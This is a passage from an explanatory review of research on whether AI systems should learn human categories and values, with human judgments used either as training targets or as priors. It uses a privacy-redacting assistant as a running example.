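A few experiments ask people about an AI system's labels. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024) describes one in which 225 people rated how much they agreed with labels for 60 pictures, such as "This is a medal". Some saw only the label, some also saw an empty explanation, and some saw a meaningful one that mentioned the object's characteristics. The paper concludes that detailed explanations can reduce agreement. An explanation gives people something to check, so they may notice a flaw they would otherwise have missed, or disagree with the explanation while accepting the label.

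In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023), participants also label a picture before they see the model's label. They can then ask for one explanation after another until they are convinced or give up. One kind of explanation is the most similar picture from the model's training examples, which should persuade people if the exemplar account is right. By contrast, participants in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) predicted which label an AI system had chosen, which they could do correctly even if they thought the label was wrong.

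These pictures show familiar things, and most have a correct label. There seems to be no published experiment in which people saw how an AI system extended a category from a few examples to disputed cases, then judged whether it was right. The other studies in this section concern predictions, advice and preferences, so they can't establish that people accept an AI's extensions more readily when they resemble human ones.

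Such a test could use the assistant that removes private information. Users would first say what they would do with a set of details that included the running route. Each user would then watch one of two assistants, which would make equal numbers of mistakes. One would leave in an electrician's advertised cell phone number, which people might disagree about, and the other would leave in a home address. Both assistants would then remove the running route, but only some users would be given the reason, which is that the route starts at the runner's front door.

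If human-like mistakes make people more accepting, users of the first assistant should accept the removal more often, even if they had said the route could stay in. If they accept it more often only when they get no reason, they are probably relying on the assistant's record. If they still accept it a month later, when they see the route again without the assistant's decision, the assistant has changed what they count as private.

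## Human judgments as a training target or a starting assumption

Developers can use findings about human categories in two ways. They can use people's judgments as a training target, so that the model learns to reproduce them. Or they can give the model human-like starting assumptions, called a prior, that examples and corrections can override.

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people consider a running route private. An assistant trained to reproduce the survey will estimate a 70% chance that any user wants a route removed. Suppose one user has put back the routes in four reports. If the assistant treats the survey as a prior with the weight of four decisions, its estimate for this user falls to (0.7 × 4 + 0) / (4 + 4) = 35%. If the survey has the weight of 100 decisions, the estimate is still 67%. The two uses therefore differ by degree, because a prior works like a target in practice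 when no realistic number of corrections can shift it.

### Learning from the spread of people's answers

Image classifiers usually learn from one label per picture, even when people disagree about what the picture shows. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues trained classifiers on all the answers people gave. They had 2,571 people sort small pictures into ten categories, such as "bird", "deer" and "truck". The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 for each of 10,000 pictures.

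During training, a model receives a penalty for each picture:

- Penalty = −Σ (share of people who chose the label) × ln(probability the model gives the label)

The penalty, summed over all ten labels, is lowest when the model's probability for each label equals the share of people who chose it. If 60% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, a model that is 60% sure of "cat" gets a penalty of 0.67, and one that is 99% sure gets 1.85. Training on the majority's label alone would favor the second model.

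Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network both ways. Training on the spread of answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to differ more from the training pictures. It also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

The harder set comes closest to testing category extension, because it included zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer". But the researchers chose those labels, and many people would deny that a zebra is a horse. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the networks applied "horse" to the same animals as people do.

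The researchers also chose low-resolution pictures partly because people's answers to them vary. Much of the disagreement may have been about what was in the picture, whereas people who disagree about whether a running route is private can all see the map clearly.

### Adjusting what a vision model treats as similar

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used human similarity judgments as the training target. They found that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad categories, such as the one that includes both dogs and fish as animals. One model represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background.

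The researchers started with 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least. These answers covered only 1,854 pictures, so the researchers used a model to produce more:

1. They adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", so that its similarities predicted people's choices and how uncertain those choices were.
2. They used the teacher to group more than a million other pictures into 500 clusters.
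3. They drew 10 million sets of three pictures, with two from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate the chance that people would pick each picture as the odd one out.
4. They fine-tuned other vision models to match these estimates, which they call the AligNet data set.

They then tested the models on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people.

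| What the three pictures show | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | How often one person agreed with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two members of one class and one of another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Some models score higher than the people in the last column, but they don't necessarily understand the pictures better. According to a 2024 preprint of the paper, that column compares each person with the majority of the others. A model that always gives the most popular answer will agree with the majority more often than a typical person does.

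Fine-tuning also helped the models extend categories. Given one labeled picture of each category, the fine-tuned models classified new pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognize others. The researchers scored these tests against the data sets' labels, so the results show that human-like similarities can make a model more accurate, but not that people would agree with its mistakes.

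### From similar actions to similar verdicts

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used human judgments more like a prior. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models.

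A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores to learn people's moral ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action from a set of 25 and received a score close to people's average rating. Afterward, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

The program worked much like the exemplar rule. Suppose it has learned that stealing candy rates 10 out of 100 and buying a bicycle rates 80, and it now has to predict the rating for stealing a bicycle. If its similarity scores give stealing candy 90% of the weight, it predicts 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. If they give buying a bicycle 80% of the weight, because both actions involve a bicycle, it predicts 66.

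The more closely a model's similarity scores matched people's, the better the program's choices were, both during learning and among the new actions. The similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. The same pattern held for nearly all of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is. Human-like similarities didn't reliably help with new actions there, perhaps because difficulty depends too much on the individual.

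This is fairly good evidence that human-like similarities help a system learn what people value, because the program's only information about the actions was the similarity scores and the feedback. But the result is a correlation across models, and some models' scores may have matched people's because they already reflected moral differences. The researchers also ran simulations with corrupted similarities, but they had computed the correct similarities from the moral scores, so corrupting them was almost certain to make learning worse.

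This study compared the program's choices among new cases with people's ratings of those cases, which the picture studies did not do. But the raters were English speakers in the United States, and they never saw what the program chose.

### Putting a prior into a network

A Bayesian model has an explicit prior, but a neural network has no obvious place to put one. McCoy and Griffiths proposed a solution in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). A researcher draws many concepts at random from the prior, generates examples of each, and trains a network on the resulting small learning problems. Concepts that are likely under the prior appear more often in training, so the network learns to favor them.

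*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) did this with a prior that favors short logical rules, such as "green or a triangle". After training on 10,000 concepts, the network learned Medin and Schaffer's "5-4" categories from the nine studied cards. Its answers about those cards and seven new ones accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. For the new card that matched category A's prototype, people chose A 82% of the time, and the network gave A an 84% chance. Without the prior, the same network gave A a 52% chance for every card.

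The method worked less well for a category whose rule takes longer to state, in which the last two features of a card had to match. The network learned the eight studied cards almost perfectly. But it gave one new card that followed the rule a 14% chance of belonging, while people included it 66% of the time. It gave a 79% chance to another new card that broke the rule, while people included that one 36% of the time. The researchers think the network was trained on too few concepts of this kind.

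In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) combined a prior with human judgments as a training target. They first trained a network on 100,000 artificial problems to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game, which considers 5,084 candidate categories. They then fine-tuned the network on people's answers about 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 other sets.

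| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 30 |
| Network with the prior only | 0.65 | 31 |
| Network trained on people's answers only | 0.54 | 22 |
| Network with both | 0.81 | 15 |

The network with both stages also predicted people's answers best in the study's three other concept-learning tasks. Each new set of numbers was in effect a new category, so predicting answers for it tested extension, though the new sets resembled the ones used in training. The results suggest that a few hundred sets of human answers can correct a prior but can't easily replace it.

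All of these priors were for simple materials, and someone first had to write them down. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) reports that an agent can instead acquire human-like biases in related tasks by training with people's descriptions of simple grid patterns. Giving large language models a chosen prior may be harder. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that developers still rely largely on trial and error to match a training method or architecture to their data.

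Ordinary training might produce some human-like biases without this extra practice. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) investigates this possibility for word learning. It cites theoretical work suggesting that varied training data favors solutions that generalize, while uniform data favors shortcuts.

None of these projects measured endorsement. The researchers compared models only with answer keys or with people's own judgments.

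### Why a model might need people's concepts

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. They give the example of an adult and a young child dividing juice. The child thinks a tall glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into both. The two could agree that equal shares are fair but disagree about which shares are equal. Similarly, a classifier that learned to recognize wolves by the snow behind them couldn't follow an instruction to protect wolves, even if it had the right goals.

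*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. But a user's preference for one draft of a report over another doesn't show whether they chose it because of privacy, length or tone.

The juice example shows that a system has to understand people's concepts, but not that it has to use them in all its own work. An assistant could know what cooks call a vegetable and still sort plants as a botanist would. Rane and colleagues recognize that unusual thinking can be valuable, as when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go with a move the champion said no human would have made. They mainly want people and AI systems to understand each other as well as people understand one another.

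Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives a reason for going further in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People's existing moral concepts may not settle the question, and there may be no objectively correct way to extend them. People could still care whether an AI system extends those concepts the way they would, just because that way is their own.

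Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection, so a survey of their first answers would not meet it. Philosophers often describe such reflection as seeking reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. People who do this may still reach different conclusions, and Carlsmith accepts that developers would have to decide whose way of extending concepts an AI system should follow.

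### Disagreement, mistakes and missed distinctions

People disagree with each other about borderline cases, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so there may be no single human judgment to copy. Training on the spread of answers, as Peterson and colleagues did, avoids treating the majority view as unanimous. But the spread doesn't determine what an assistant should do when it must either remove a running route or leave it in.

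A harder problem is that people would disown some of their judgments, such as those that depend on false beliefs about race. A model trained to reproduce people's answers will learn these too. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment contains flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

One response is to give more weight to considered judgments. Imagine that 70 of 100 people first say a company's switchboard number is private. Twenty of them, chosen at random, then learn that the company prints the number on its website, and only 6 of the 20 still call it private. Pooling all 120 answers gives 63% for "private". Counting each of the 20 considered answers ten times gives (70 + 60) / (100 + 200) = 43%. The facts don't determine the right weight, so the developer has to choose it and be able to defend it.

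Developers would also have to decide what counts as a considered judgment. More time makes people's judgments about rules more literal, which isn't always an improvement. Carlsmith recommends collecting good examples of people extending a concept in a live situation, since academic papers mostly contain broader theoretical arguments. But in a discussion under *Value generalisation 2*, a LessWrong forum post, its author points out that people often notice that a situation is new, or that their first assessment missed something, without putting it into words. Written reasoning would leave that skill out.

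A capable system may also find patterns that people miss. When people in the number game saw 66 and 78, most overlooked "multiples of 6" or found it unconvincing, although the Bayesian model gave it a 53% chance. After fine-tuning on human answers, Lake and colleagues' network also gave little weight to it. That is right for a model of human behavior, but an assistant that missed the pattern couldn't point it out to a user who might have accepted it at once.

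Whole fields can be mistaken in this way. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong recalls that physicists once built their theories on the ether, a substance supposed to fill space. When they gave it up, they had to carry their old results over into a new framework. A model trained to reproduce the physicists' earlier judgments would have learned the ether too, whereas a model that used them as a starting assumption could have revised them as evidence came in.

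### Asking, and when asking fails

A system could use human-like assumptions in clear cases and ask the user when accounts of categorization give different answers. For example, an assistant would remove a home address without asking, because the address resembles the user's examples and could help someone harm the person who lives there. It would ask about a running route, which looks unlike the examples but poses a similar danger.

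Carlsmith describes three situations in which an AI system may be unable to rely on asking people. The case may be too complicated for them to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the wording of the question may determine the answer. The wording problem can arise even with a simple report. A user might say yes to "Should I remove the map that shows where she lives?" and no to "Should I remove the map that illustrates her training?" If the assistant can predict both answers, it has to decide which question is fair, so it needs a good concept of manipulation before it asks.

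An AI system's concepts may not all have to match people's exactly. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared AI systems with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but still handle most new pictures reasonably well. Similarly, a system could have a slightly unusual concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "shmonesty", and still behave honestly whenever it matters.

An audience member objected that small differences grow when a system searches for extreme options. Two people who agree about ordinary cases may disagree completely about the best possible outcome. Carlsmith agreed that this was concerning, and suggested that a system should use such concepts to rule out actions rather than try to maximize them. For example, an assistant that tries to make a report as private as possible might delete every name, while one that only rules out private details will produce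 a usable report even if its concept of "private" is slightly off.

### Which use fits which question

Human judgments make most sense as a training target when people's answers are the standard, as when a grocery website needs to know whether its customers look for tomatoes under "vegetables". Training on the spread of answers would also show the developer where customers disagree.

When a particular user has to endorse the result, other people's judgments are only evidence of what that user will accept, so they work better as a prior than as a training target. The prior's weight should depend on how much users differ. A developer could estimate the weight by hiding some of each user's past corrections and checking which value best predicts them. If nearly everyone agrees about home addresses, the prior for addresses can be strong. If users disagree about running routes but each user is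 consistent, the prior for routes should be weak enough for a few corrections to override it.

The experiments support this choice only indirectly. The clearest successes with priors involve small networks, cards and numbers. Fine-tuning a large model can also change its behavior in ways one wouldn't expect from the examples. A developer who wants to use both methods could start with a prior and then fine-tune on human answers, as Lake and colleagues did, but use considered answers for the fine-tuning.

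A user's corrections also should not override everything. If a user puts four colleagues' medical results back into a report, the assistant may still need to treat such results as private for the colleagues' sake.
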